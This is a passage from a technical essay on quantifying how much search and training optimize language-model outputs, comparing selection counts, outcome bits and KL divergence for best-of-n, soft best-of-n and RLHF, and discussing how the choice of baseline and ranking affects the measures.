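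Counting only distinct candidates to fix this can give too low a figure. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer 999 times in 1,000 and an excellent one otherwise. If 1,000 draws include the excellent answer, the two distinct candidates count as 1 bit, while the excellent answer is worth 9.97 outcome bits. Without the 999 copies of the mediocre answer, the program would probably never have reached the excellent one. It also isn't always clear what counts as a copy. If the ranking separates two nearly identical programs by a microsecond of running time, outcome bits rise along with the count, although no user would notice the improvement.

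Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, shows that a larger count can improve results very little. He tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a model trained to write proofs in the formal language Lean, on 244 theorems. It solved 38 with up to 16 attempts each and 42 with up to 32. Doubling the limit again to 64 added another bit to the count, but the model solved no more theorems. When he instead started most attempts with one of 14 standard opening moves, the model solved 55 theorems with a limit of 16 and 60 with a limit of 64. Burton attributes the plateau to the model's narrow range of strategies. The plateau alone is weak evidence for that, since it would also appear if the model could prove the remaining theorems only once in 10,000 attempts. The gain from varying the openings is much better evidence, and it also shows that equal counts can give very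 different results when the candidates are generated differently.

### Saturation under a verifier

Suppose the base policy passes a verifier once in 1,000 attempts, and all passes count as equally good. A passing response scores $\log_2 1{,}000 = 9.97$ outcome bits, however many draws it took to find, and a failing one scores 0. The chance that at least one of $n$ draws passes is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the pass rate. d'Aliberti and colleagues call this chance pass@K, where $K$ is the number of draws. The average number of outcome bits is this chance times 9.97.

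| Draws | Selection count | Chance of a pass | Average outcome bits with the verifier | Average outcome bits without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 1.0% | 0.10 | 4.23 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 9.5% | 0.95 | 7.48 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 63.2% | 6.30 | 10.80 |
| 10,000 | 13.29 | 99.995% | 9.97 | 14.12 |
| 100,000 | 16.61 | practically 100% | 9.97 | 17.44 |

With few draws, most runs find nothing, so the average score is far below the count, though the rare successes score far above it. With ten draws, for example, the count is 3.32 bits and a pass scores 6.64 bits more. The union bound limits the chance of a pass to 1%, which is close to the actual chance of 0.996%.

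A program with a verifier can stop at the first candidate that passes. If we include only the draws it made, the count then depends on luck. A pass on the third draw gives 1.6 bits and a pass on the 3,000th gives 11.6, even though the two solutions are equally good and both are worth 9.97 outcome bits. The count is a fair record of how much searching was done, but the ceiling from the union bound doesn't apply to it, because the stopping point depends on the results. For that bound, $n$ has to be the largest number of draws the program would have made if none had passed.

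Without early stopping, every tenfold increase in draws adds 3.32 bits to the count, but the average with the verifier can never exceed 9.97 bits. Increasing the draws from 1,000 to 100,000 raises that average by 3.7 bits, and nearly all of that gain comes by the 10,000th draw.

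## The third view: measure how far the output distribution has moved

Further training can make a model's very first response better than before. With only one candidate, the selection count is zero, even if the training changed the model a great deal. The third view measures the change itself. It compares the base policy $\pi_0$ with a new policy $\pi$, the distribution of whatever a procedure returns, and the procedure can be training, search or both. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

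$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The ratio is how many times more likely a response has become. The KL is the average of the ratio's logarithm over the new policy's responses.

Suppose the base policy answers a question "yes" and "no" equally often, and the new policy answers "yes" three times in four. "Yes" is now 1.5 times as likely, a log ratio of 0.585 bits, and "no" is half as likely, a log ratio of −1 bit. The KL is $0.75\times0.585-0.25\times1=0.19$ bits. A policy that always gave the same answer, whether "yes" or "no", would have a KL of 1 bit.

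KL is closest to outcome bits when a program keeps sampling responses until one lands in a chosen set. If the set has probability $w$ under the base policy, every response in it becomes $1/w$ times as likely, so the KL is exactly $\log(1/w)$. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) uses this example to explain why KL measures how much optimization a process has done. If the set contains all the responses that pass a verifier, and only those, each one is also worth $\log_2(1/w)$ outcome bits, so the two measures agree.

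### The case for KL

We can use KL to compare training and search on the same scale. To estimate it for a trained model, we sample responses from that model, compute each response's probability under both the trained and original models, and average the log ratios. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI typically reached a KL of around 10 nats (14.4 bits) with reinforcement learning before the results started to get worse. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per prompt to reach the same KL. We can't use the selection count for this comparison, because the trained model uses only one draw per prompt.

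KL also needs no ranking. An auditor with access to the original and fine-tuned models could measure how much they differ without knowing what the developer was trying to achieve. Computing outcome bits requires stating that aim first.

And developers already use it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

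where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the base policy. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the responses with the highest reward, however odd they were. With it, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is an exponential tilt of the base policy. If one response's reward is $\beta$ higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e$. A response with probability zero under the base policy still has probability zero.

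### The formula for best-of-n

A trained model can report the probability of a response, but a best-of-n program can't, so its KL has to come from a calculation. Assume there are no ties and every response is very rare. Let $u=1-q$ be the share of the base policy's responses that score lower than $y$. For $y$ to win, the other $n-1$ draws must all score lower, which happens with probability $u^{n-1}$, and $y$ could have been any of the $n$ draws. Best-of-n therefore makes $y$ about $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, start from the same expression. The KL is the average of its logarithm,

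$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u].$$

The winner's $u$ is the largest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, so it is below $e^{-s}$ with probability $e^{-ns}$. This means that $-\ln u$ follows the same rule as the light bulbs in the derivation of average outcome bits, but with an average life of $1/n$. Substituting $-1/n$ for $\mathbb{E}[\ln u]$ gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}\ \text{nats}.$$

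For 1,000 draws, this is 5.91 nats, or 8.52 bits. The table compares it with the other two measures, all in bits and assuming no ties.

| Draws | Selection count | KL | Average outcome bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 3.01 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 | 7.48 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 | 10.80 |

Beyond small $n$, the gaps between the columns hardly change. The KL is lower than the count by $(n-1)/n$ nats, which approaches 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, as $n$ grows. Only a response better than everything else the base policy writes becomes $n$ times as likely. A typical winner has a $q$ of about $1/n$, so the factor $u^{n-1}$ reduces its ratio to about $n/e$. Outcome bits are higher than the count by about 0.83 bits because a run occasionally finds a response far rarer than one in $n$, and on a log scale these lucky runs raise the average more than unlucky runs lower it.

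KL and outcome bits differ partly because they have different zero points. An unselected response averages 1.44 outcome bits, while the base policy's KL from itself is 0. A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests a correction modelled on KL. It takes the new policy's average outcome bits and subtracts the average its responses would get if we ranked them against the new policy itself. Without ties, the subtracted average is 1.44 bits for every policy, so the correction only subtracts the baseline. For best-of-100, it leaves 6.04 bits, which is still 0.83 bits more than the KL.

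The order of the two policies in the KL also matters. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives $n-1-\ln n$ nats as the limit for best-of-n in the opposite direction, where the average runs over the base policy's responses. For 1,000 draws that is 1,431 bits. The value is so large because most of the base policy's responses have almost no chance of being the best of 1,000, and the average includes all of them.

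### When responses repeat

Many papers used the formula as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound, and that the true KL can be far lower. In their simplest example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 is better. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all $n$ draws are 0, which has probability $2^{-n}$. With two draws, it returns 1 three times in four, as in the "yes" and "no" example, and the true KL is 0.19 bits, but the formula gives 0.28. With ten draws, the true KL is 0.99 bits, but the formula gives 2.02. The true KL never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula's value keeps growing with $n$.

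The formula fails when the program draws the same response repeatedly. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ nats. For 1,000 draws and responses rarer than one in a billion, that is a negligible 0.002 nats. But if the best response has a probability of 1%, a thousand draws almost always include it. The program then returns it almost every time, and the KL is $\log_2 100=6.64$ bits instead of the 8.52 the formula gives. Beirami and colleagues found the same problem in Google's Gemma 9B. For prompts with little variety in the answers, such as a question about the capital of France, the formula was already loose at about 20 draws. They picked the prompts to illustrate the point, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

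The formula can overestimate the KL but not underestimate it, so it is still safe to use for limiting the KL. Papers that plotted rewards against the formula made best-of-n look slightly worse than it was. An upper bound is also enough for some theoretical work. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it to relate best-of-n to reinforcement learning with a limit on KL.

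For a closer figure, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the base policy's probability $\varepsilon$ of the response that the program returned:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\left(\ln n+(n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{n-1}{n}\right)+\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right)\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is the chance that $n$ fresh draws would all miss this response. If the draws would almost certainly all miss it, the first term dominates and the estimate is close to the old formula. If the draws would almost certainly include it, the estimate is close to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, the KL of a policy that always returns this response. In the example with ten draws of 0 or 1, the estimator gives 0.99 bits, which is correct to two decimal places.

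The estimate never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that its average is never below the true KL, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this. The estimate can also vary a lot from run to run. In one of their examples, the best of five responses has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. The KL stays near 2 bits until the program makes thousands of draws, then climbs towards 13.3 bits as the best response starts to appear. Around that transition, the estimate depends on whether a run finds the best response.

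If a program draws responses until one reaches a threshold, and it succeeds on draw $M$, the estimate of the KL is $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac{1}{M-1}$ nats, or zero if the first draw succeeds. A success on the fourth draw gives 1.83 nats, or 2.64 bits. Beirami and colleagues prove that the average over many runs is exactly the KL.

### Win rates

A policy's win rate is how often its response beats a fresh one from the base policy, with a tie counting as half a win. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't have a win rate above $n/(n+1)$. If we draw $n+1$ responses and give $n$ to best-of-n and the last to its opponent, then without ties each response is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins $n$ times in $n+1$. Ties lower the win rate. For example, if the base policy returns 0 and 1 equally often and 1 is better, the win rate can't exceed 75%, because even a policy that always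 returns 1 ties half the time.

Without ties, the win rate is the average of $1-q$. It therefore depends on the same share, $q$, as outcome bits, but it barely changes once responses are very good. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 raises the win rate only from 99.0% to 99.9% but adds 3.3 outcome bits.

Gui and colleagues found that the policy with the highest win rate at a given KL is an exponential tilt, $\pi\propto\pi_0e^{cu}$, where $u$ is the response's rank and a larger $c$ means a larger KL. This has the same form as the solution for RLHF, with rank in place of reward. Best-of-n comes very close to this optimum. The biggest difference is at two draws, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy with the same KL wins 67.6%.

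Drawing until a response reaches a threshold wastes slightly more KL than best-of-n. A threshold that 2.7% of responses pass gives the same KL as best-of-100, 5.22 bits, but its win rate is 98.7% rather than 99.0%, and its responses average 6.66 outcome bits rather than 7.48. It needs only 37 draws on average, though, so a developer who cares mainly about compute might prefer it.

Gui and colleagues also doubt KL as a measure. They trained Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, to imitate best-of-8 on dialogue and summarization, and compared it with models from other training methods. Some of those models had similar win rates but wrote responses nearly twice as long, and the estimated KL didn't reflect the large differences in length. They suggest that KL is very hard to estimate from a limited sample because the space of responses is so large, and that policies with equal KL can behave quite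 differently. The second point seems to hold even if the KL is known exactly. A program that always returns the longest of four responses from a model has a KL of at most 0.92 bits from that model, but users would certainly notice the longer responses.

### Soft best-of-n

The result about win rates doesn't hold for average reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible responses, whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The base policy's average reward is 0.086. Best-of-2 raises it to 0.145 with a KL of 0.12 bits, but an exponential tilt with the same KL raises it to 0.174. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, not how much better the third response is than the second, so it shifts too much probability to the second.

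Soft best-of-n draws $n$ responses and picks one at random, choosing response $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\beta}$. As the temperature $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. As $\beta$ grows, the choice becomes uniform and the output distribution returns to the base policy. With more draws, the output distribution approaches the exponential tilt, and Verdun and colleagues prove that the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) point out in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* that RLHF aims for the same distribution when its KL penalty coefficient equals $\beta$. A search with enough draws and an ideal training run therefore reach the same policy, with the same KL, even though the search has an enormous selection count and the training run has none.

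Which method is better depends on the goal. Sriraman and Block prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal for the win rate if the reward model usually agrees with the true preferences.

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, show that the KL of soft best-of-n never exceeds that of the exponential tilt it approximates. They also give an upper bound that is easy to estimate. For each batch of draws, take $\log_2 n$ and subtract the entropy of the selection probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. If four candidates have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.36 bits and the result is 0.64 bits. Equal probabilities give zero, and certainty about one candidate gives the full selection count of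 2 bits. The average over many batches is at least the true KL, and exceeds the KL of the exponential tilt by less than $\ln 2$ nats, which is exactly 1 bit. (Their numerical search suggests that the real limit is nearer 0.2 bits.)

An earlier bound, which Phan and colleagues credit to Aminian and colleagues, used only the number of draws and the range of the rewards. Phan and colleagues tested both bounds on a model with eight possible outputs, moving the high rewards from common outputs to rare ones. The true KL rose sharply, and the new bound rose with it, but the old bound stayed the same. The definition of KL doesn't involve a ranking, but when a method selects by reward, the KL still depends on how rare the rewarded responses were.

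### A large KL with few outcome bits

Suppose a policy always returns the same middling response. The base policy writes that exact response with probability $2^{-200}$, but writes one at least as good half the time. The policy's KL divergence from the base policy is therefore 200 bits, while its response scores only 1 outcome bit. To a user, the policy is no better than one that picks a typical response each time.

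Something must have pushed the policy very hard to make it return that exact response every time. If someone's goal was to get that exact string, the response would be worth 200 outcome bits by their ranking. But KL doesn't distinguish movement towards the goal we care about from any other movement. Training that changes a model's spelling or usual opening phrase adds to the KL, just as training that improves its proofs does.

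KL also averages over responses, so it can be small even when the probability of one response has changed a lot. If the base policy writes something harmful once in a million responses, a policy with a KL of only 1 bit could write it in nearly 7% of them. Best-of-4 has a similar KL but can't make any response more than four times as likely, so it would write the harmful response at most four times in a million. Someone who looked only at KL would judge the two policies almost equally safe.

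### How many outcome bits a KL allows

A high average of outcome bits does require a large KL. The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for any function $f$ of the response:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{f}].$$

It follows from the fact that KL is never negative, applied to $\pi$ and the exponential tilt $\pi_0e^f$. Now let $f=\lambda\ln(1/q)$, where $\lambda$ is any number between 0 and 1. On the left we get $\lambda$ times the average outcome nats. On the right, $e^f=q^{-\lambda}$. Under the base policy without ties, $q$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of $q^{-\lambda}$ is

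$$\int_0^1q^{-\lambda}\,dq=\frac{1}{1-\lambda}.$$

Ties can only make this average smaller. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$\text{average outcome nats}\le\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}-\ln(1-\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

Every value of $\lambda$ gives a valid limit, so we can use the lowest limit. For best-of-100, which has a KL of 3.62 nats, the lowest limit is 6.49 nats, or 9.4 bits, at about $\lambda=0.85$. The actual average is 7.5 bits. When the KL is zero, the limit approaches 1 nat as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and 1 nat is exactly the average for an unselected response.

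Best-of-100 falls short of the limit because it can't make any response more than 100 times as likely. A policy that weights each response in proportion to $q^{-0.85}$ would reach 9.4 bits with the same KL. Compared with best-of-100, it would return extremely rare responses more often and merely very good ones less often, so it would be close to optimal for outcome bits, as best-of-n is for win rate.

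With the best choice of $\lambda$, the inequality implies that a policy averaging $m \ge 1$ outcome nats must have a KL of at least $m-1-\ln m$ nats from the base policy. For example, a method that averages 20 outcome bits must have a KL of at least 14.8 bits. This bound could be useful where KL is hard to estimate but good responses are easy to recognise. A high KL does not guarantee a high average of outcome bits, as the policy that always returns one middling response shows.

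### Garrabrant's proposal

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has proposed a measure that combines KL with a goal. It is the smallest divergence from the default distribution needed to achieve at least the same expected utility as the policy being measured. Any movement beyond that minimum does not count. The policy that always returns one middling response has a KL of 200 bits, but if its utility is no higher than the base policy's average, the minimum is zero, because the base policy already does at least as well.

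With the reward as the utility, the measure gives best-of-2 a score of 0.06 bits on Verdun and colleagues' three responses. An exponential tilt could have reached the same average reward of 0.145 with that much KL, about half of the 0.12 bits that best-of-2 used. Best-of-2 is much closer to the minimum if we care about the win rate instead. When there are no ties, it has a KL of 0.28 bits, and a win rate of two thirds requires at least 0.25 bits.

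These figures average over the new policy's responses, as elsewhere in this section. Garrabrant's idea works with any measure of disturbance, but the original formula uses KL in the opposite direction. That direction gives an infinite score to a policy that always passes a verifier, because the policy never produces the failures that the base policy sometimes does. In the direction used here, the score is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the base policy's pass rate, which equals the outcome bits of a passing response.

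If a policy lowers expected utility, the proposal gives it a negative score, whose size is the smallest divergence that would bring the policy back to its original expected utility. Doubling every utility or adding a constant doesn't change the score, but the score can't be calculated from a ranking of outputs alone.

Garrabrant's measure also can't be an average of scores for individual responses, as outcome bits are. Suppose the base policy passes a verifier half the time. The base policy scores 0 bits, and a policy that always passes scores 1. A program that flips a fair coin to choose between the two policies passes three times in four. If the measure were an average over responses, this program would score 0.5 bits, but it scores 0.19.

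## Dependence on the outcome space and the default distribution

To calculate outcome bits, we have to decide what counts as an outcome and how probable each outcome is by default. Suppose a language model correctly answers a four-option question in 100 tokens. Depending on those two decisions, we could assign its response 1,661, 2 or 0.15 bits.

This response scores 1,661 bits if the outcomes are all strings of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, every string is equally likely, and the response ranks above all the others. There are $100{,}000^{100}=10^{500}$ such strings, and $\log_2 10^{500}\approx 1{,}661$. Requiring the exact wording makes little difference, since the score would drop by only 40 bits if a trillion other strings were just as good.

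Most of the score reflects the text being fluent. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which is how many plausible next tokens a model effectively chooses between. A model that always chose evenly between two tokens would have a branching factor of 2. On MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of a four-option multiple-choice test, six models built on Llama had branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35. At that rate, writing 100 tokens involves about as much choice as 30 to 43 coin flips, or 30 to 43 bits. The other 1,600 or so bits of the score come from the difference between what a model would write anyway and a random string of tokens.

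The score of 2 bits comes from taking the four options as the outcomes and treating them as equally likely. If we instead use the base policy's probabilities, and it picks the right option 90% of the time, the right answer scores $\log_2(1/0.9)=0.15$ bits. If the base policy were right only 10% of the time, the same answer would score 3.3 bits.

### Equal weights in biology

Biologists call the equal-weight version of the measure "functional information", and rank configurations by how well they perform some function. In *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007) give the example of a ten-letter message telling the fire department about a fire at Main and Maple Streets. They estimate that about 1,000 of the $26^{10}$ possible strings, including FIREONMAIN and some misspellings, would bring a quick response, which gives such a message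 about 37 bits of functional information.

The fraction of possible strings that work depends on the permitted length. Four letters are too few for a clear message. The example message names the fire and both streets in 22 letters, and it still works whatever letters follow. Each extra letter then multiplies both the number of working strings and the number of possible strings by 26, so the fraction stays the same. If only one exact string counted as good, each extra letter would add 4.7 bits to the measured optimization.

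For RNA, equal weights describe a real experiment. Researchers looking for RNA molecules that bind to a target start with up to $10^{16}$ random sequences in a test tube, so the fraction is roughly the chance that a molecule from the tube works. Hazen and colleagues cite a finding that binding the molecule GTP ten times as strongly takes about 10 more bits, so such sequences are about a thousand times rarer. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, published in 2023, still uses the measure. For text, a score based on the base policy predicts how long anyone would need to sample to match the response, but the 1,661 bits don't, because nobody gets text by drawing tokens with equal probability.

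### Grouping strings into answers

Many responses give the same final answer, and we can treat either the responses or the answers as outcomes. Suppose the base policy has 1,000 equally likely responses to the four-option question. Of these, 900 conclude A, which is correct, 60 conclude B, 30 conclude C and 10 conclude D. If we count responses, the share that is correct is 900/1,000, and a correct response scores 0.15 bits. If we count each answer once, the share is 1/4, and the same response scores 2 bits.

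With the base policy as the default distribution, it doesn't matter which we use. Answer A has a total probability of 0.9, so the score is 0.15 bits either way. More generally, let $g(y)$ be the answer given in response $y$, and suppose that the ranking depends only on the answer. Then if one response is good enough to count towards $q$, so is every other response with the same answer. We can add up the probabilities response by response or answer by answer:

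$$q=\sum_{y':\,g(y')\succeq g(y)}\pi_0(y'\mid x)=\sum_{a\succeq g(y)}P_0(a),$$

where $P_0(a)$ is the total probability of all responses that give answer $a$.

This makes $q$ easier to estimate, because we only have to look at final answers. A program that extracts the answers can list "0.5" and "1/2" separately or together, provided that it ranks them equally. Outcomes that never happen don't matter either. If we add an absurd fifth option that the model never picks, the score from counting outcomes rises from 2 bits to 2.32, but the score under the base policy stays the same.

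Grouping responses by answer changes $q$ if the ranking also distinguishes between responses with the same answer. Suppose a user wants a correct answer with a clear explanation, and only 5 of the 1,000 responses are at least as good as the one a search found. That response scores 7.6 bits, but it would score only 0.15 bits if we grouped all the correct responses together. Merging neighbouring levels of a ranking can only create ties, so it never raises a score.

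### States of the world

Often we care less about the text itself than about what happens after someone uses it. If the environment always reacted to the same text in the same way, states of the world would just be another way to group responses. All the programs that run correctly might lead to the same state, for example, and $q$ would stay the same whether we ranked the programs by their results or ranked the results directly. But the environment usually adds some luck of its own. Let $E(\cdot\mid y')$ be the distribution of what happens after response $y'$. The share for a state $w$ is

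$$q(w)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_0,\;w'\sim E(\cdot\mid y')}\left[\,w'\succeq w\,\right].$$

Suppose a charity uses a model to write fundraising emails. Emails from the base policy bring in a donation 5% of the time. A search finds an email that succeeds 10% of the time, and only one in 1,000 of the base policy's emails is at least as effective. If we rank emails by their chance of success, this one scores 10 bits. If we rank states of the world by whether the recipient donates, a donation scores $\log_2 20=4.3$ bits and no donation scores 0. The better email then averages 0.43 bits, compared with 0.22 for emails from the base policy.

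The email is very hard to match by sampling, but no email has much influence on what its recipient does. A single result is therefore poor evidence about the search, since a dull email that reaches a generous person also scores 4.3 bits. The charity would have to send about 220 emails of each kind to expect the difference between their average scores to reach two standard errors.

When outcomes are states of the world, the default can also be the model writing nothing. If one person in 1,000 would have donated without an email, a donation scores 10 bits against that default. The 10 bits reflect everything that went into the email, including the model's training, whereas the 4.3 bits reflect only what made a donation more likely than it would be with an ordinary email from the same model.

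### Prompts, temperature and truncation

Even with the base policy as the default, we have to fix the prompt, the sampling settings and the model version. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses "base model" for any fixed distribution under which it estimates an event's probability, even if that distribution comes from a model with extensive further training. It holds the input fixed, whereas *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines rarity over an explicit distribution of prompts.

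A prompt can contain much of the optimization. Suppose a plain request produces a working program once in 1,000 attempts, and half the time with a hint added. A working program then scores about 10 bits if the baseline is the plain request, and 1 bit if the baseline includes the hint. If someone found the hint by trying hundreds of prompts, the second baseline leaves the optimization from that search out of the measurement. A measurement of the whole search should use a baseline with the prompt that was available before the search began.

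The score also depends on the sampling temperature. In the earlier example with four possible tokens, token D had a probability of 0.05. If D is the only correct answer, it scores 4.3 bits at temperature 1, 7.2 bits at temperature 0.5 and 3.1 bits at temperature 2. The differences grow over a long response. If a good result requires the less likely of two options at each of 20 points, and that option has a probability of 40% each time, the result scores 26 bits at temperature 1 and 34 at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the base policy has only one response. Anything better scores infinitely many bits and everything else scores zero, so the measure is useless.

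Truncation can also produce infinite scores. A sampler with top-p at 0.9 gives token D a probability of exactly zero, so if D is the only correct answer, $q$ is zero. The order of truncation and temperature can also matter. If C is the only correct answer, it scores 4.0 bits when the sampler truncates before applying a temperature of 0.5, but its score is infinite when the sampler applies the temperature first. As with an answer that only a person could write, an infinite score means that the result came from a source other than the baseline sampler, such as a run with different settings. A baseline without truncation would usually give it a finite score.

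For ordinary correct answers, truncation usually lowers the score, because it removes mistakes and so makes correct answers more common. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU-STEM at several settings. The table converts some of their results into outcome bits for a correct answer, as if each model had the same chance of success on every question.

| Model | Accuracy at temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Bits | Accuracy at temperature 1, no truncation | Bits |
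|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 78.0% | 0.36 | 63.5% | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 0.35 | 75.9% | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 0.89 | 37.0% | 1.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 0.67 | 50.5% | 0.99 |

Counting options would give 2 bits in every case. The settings have less effect on the Instruct models, which were further trained to follow instructions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to these models' lower branching factors, which leave the sampler fewer plausible tokens to choose from. The effect isn't always small, though, since the 8B Instruct model still lost a fifth of its accuracy.

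### Why better training lowers the score

Suppose an older version of a model writes a valid proof of a theorem once in 1,000 attempts and a newer version does so once in four. The same proof counts as about 10 bits of optimization relative to the older version and 2 bits relative to the newer one.

Yudkowsky describes this effect in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he says people give little credit for solutions they find obvious. He thought it was one reason many people in 2008 believed AI had made no progress. They were judging machines against solutions any human would find obvious, and the machines did worse. Training makes more solutions obvious to a model, in the sense that it writes them often, so it gets less credit for finding one.

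The drop of 8 bits is useful because it measures how much more common the newer training made proofs at least this good. To track progress over several years, we could keep one old version as the default, much as economists adjust prices to a single year's money. This stops working when the old version succeeds too rarely for anyone to estimate how often it does.

Adding up scores against an old version can also mislead. If the newer version writes 1,000 such proofs, each scores 8 bits higher against the old version than against the new one. That adds 8,000 bits in total, although the developer trained the model only once. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the chess program Deep Blue. The program had to search for good moves in every game, but its programmers did their work once, and people don't credit them with repeating it for each win.

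Further training can also raise scores. If it makes a model write fewer bad stories but also fewer brilliant ones, a brilliant story becomes rarer and scores more bits against the newer version. Yang and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions and match people's preferences typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5. In one series of models writing stories, the first stage of this training, on example responses, reduced it from 4.05 to 2.35.

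Supplying a few words of a model's response can have some of the same effect as training the model. Yang and colleagues had the base Llama-3-70B write responses, but whenever it was unsure of the next token, a smaller Instruct model supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the response, and the larger model's branching factor then fell. A baseline therefore has to specify both the model version and any opening words supplied to the model.

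### Objections to the baseline

Abram Demski, who works on theories of agency, doubts that we can always construct a baseline without knowing in advance where the agent is. He uses an example from Yudkowsky, who imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a distant city. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. To measure how well the friend is steering, we might compare the result with that of a driver who turns at random. But Yudkowsky's beliefs don't supply this baseline, because he expects to reach the airport whichever way the friend turns. He would have to forget that the friend is trying to get there while remembering everything else about the city. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would first need to detect agents. We could then use the measure to check whether a suspected agent is optimizing, but not to find agents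 in the first place.

Demski suggests calling something an agent if an observer who learned its choice would make the same choice. This test requires only the observer's honest beliefs, but it gives a yes-or-no answer, or at best a partial ordering of agents, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives a number.

Another critic argued that finding the right default distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Outcome bits reflect this only if the default distribution makes tacos improbable in deserts, and working out how improbable they are is most of what we wanted to learn. Critics also worry that if the probabilities are someone's beliefs, the amount of optimization depends on who is measuring it. An observer who knew everything that would happen would find no outcome improbable, and so would measure no optimization.

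A defender of the measure replied with the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, a tidy room scores 11 bits. Learning that the robot always succeeds doesn't reduce the score, because the comparison is with a room that has no robot in it. Becoming more confident that the room would stay untidy without the robot raises the score. Instead of imagining the room without the robot, one can run a controlled experiment by making the same mess twice and putting the robot in only once.

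How convincing this is depends on whether anyone can run the experiment, which is much easier in software. *Does the information increase if there is no selection?* proposes running ev, a program that simulates evolution, with selection switched off as a baseline for the information gained with selection on.

A language model is also much easier to rerun than a room. With access to the model, we can restore the same weights, prompt and settings and draw thousands of responses, while estimating a chance of 1 in 2,048 for a room would take thousands of messy rooms. The probabilities also come from a program rather than an observer's beliefs, so two people who disagree about how capable the model is will get the same estimate, apart from sampling error. Demski's objection has little force against best-of-n, because we can get the base policy by removing the few lines of code that compare the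 candidates.

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes processes that can try out many candidates before choosing one from processes that get only one attempt, such as a guided missile. Demski considers the optimization power of the first kind fairly objective, because we can compare the output with a randomly chosen candidate. A missile follows only one path, so we have to imagine the alternatives, and it is less clear what an unoptimized path would be.

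Some systems do both. Demski's example is a chess program, which compares many moves internally but can't take back a move in a real game. A model that drafts 50 emails and sends one is similar. We can easily sample more drafts, but we can't send the same person a first email twice. To get a baseline for donations, the charity would have to run a controlled experiment by sending ordinary emails to similar people, which is slower than sampling drafts.

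Even when a model can be rerun, we still have to decide what to switch off. The effects of training are spread throughout the weights, so removing them requires an earlier version of the model, and there may be several to choose from. Some of the search may also happen inside a single response. If a model considers ten approaches in its reasoning before it answers, every draw from the base policy includes that search, so switching off best-of-n doesn't remove it.

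## Dependence on the ranking

Suppose a user asks for a script that removes duplicate entries from a customer list. A search returns one script, and we compare it with 1,000 fresh scripts from the base policy. How many of them are at least as good depends on how we rank them:

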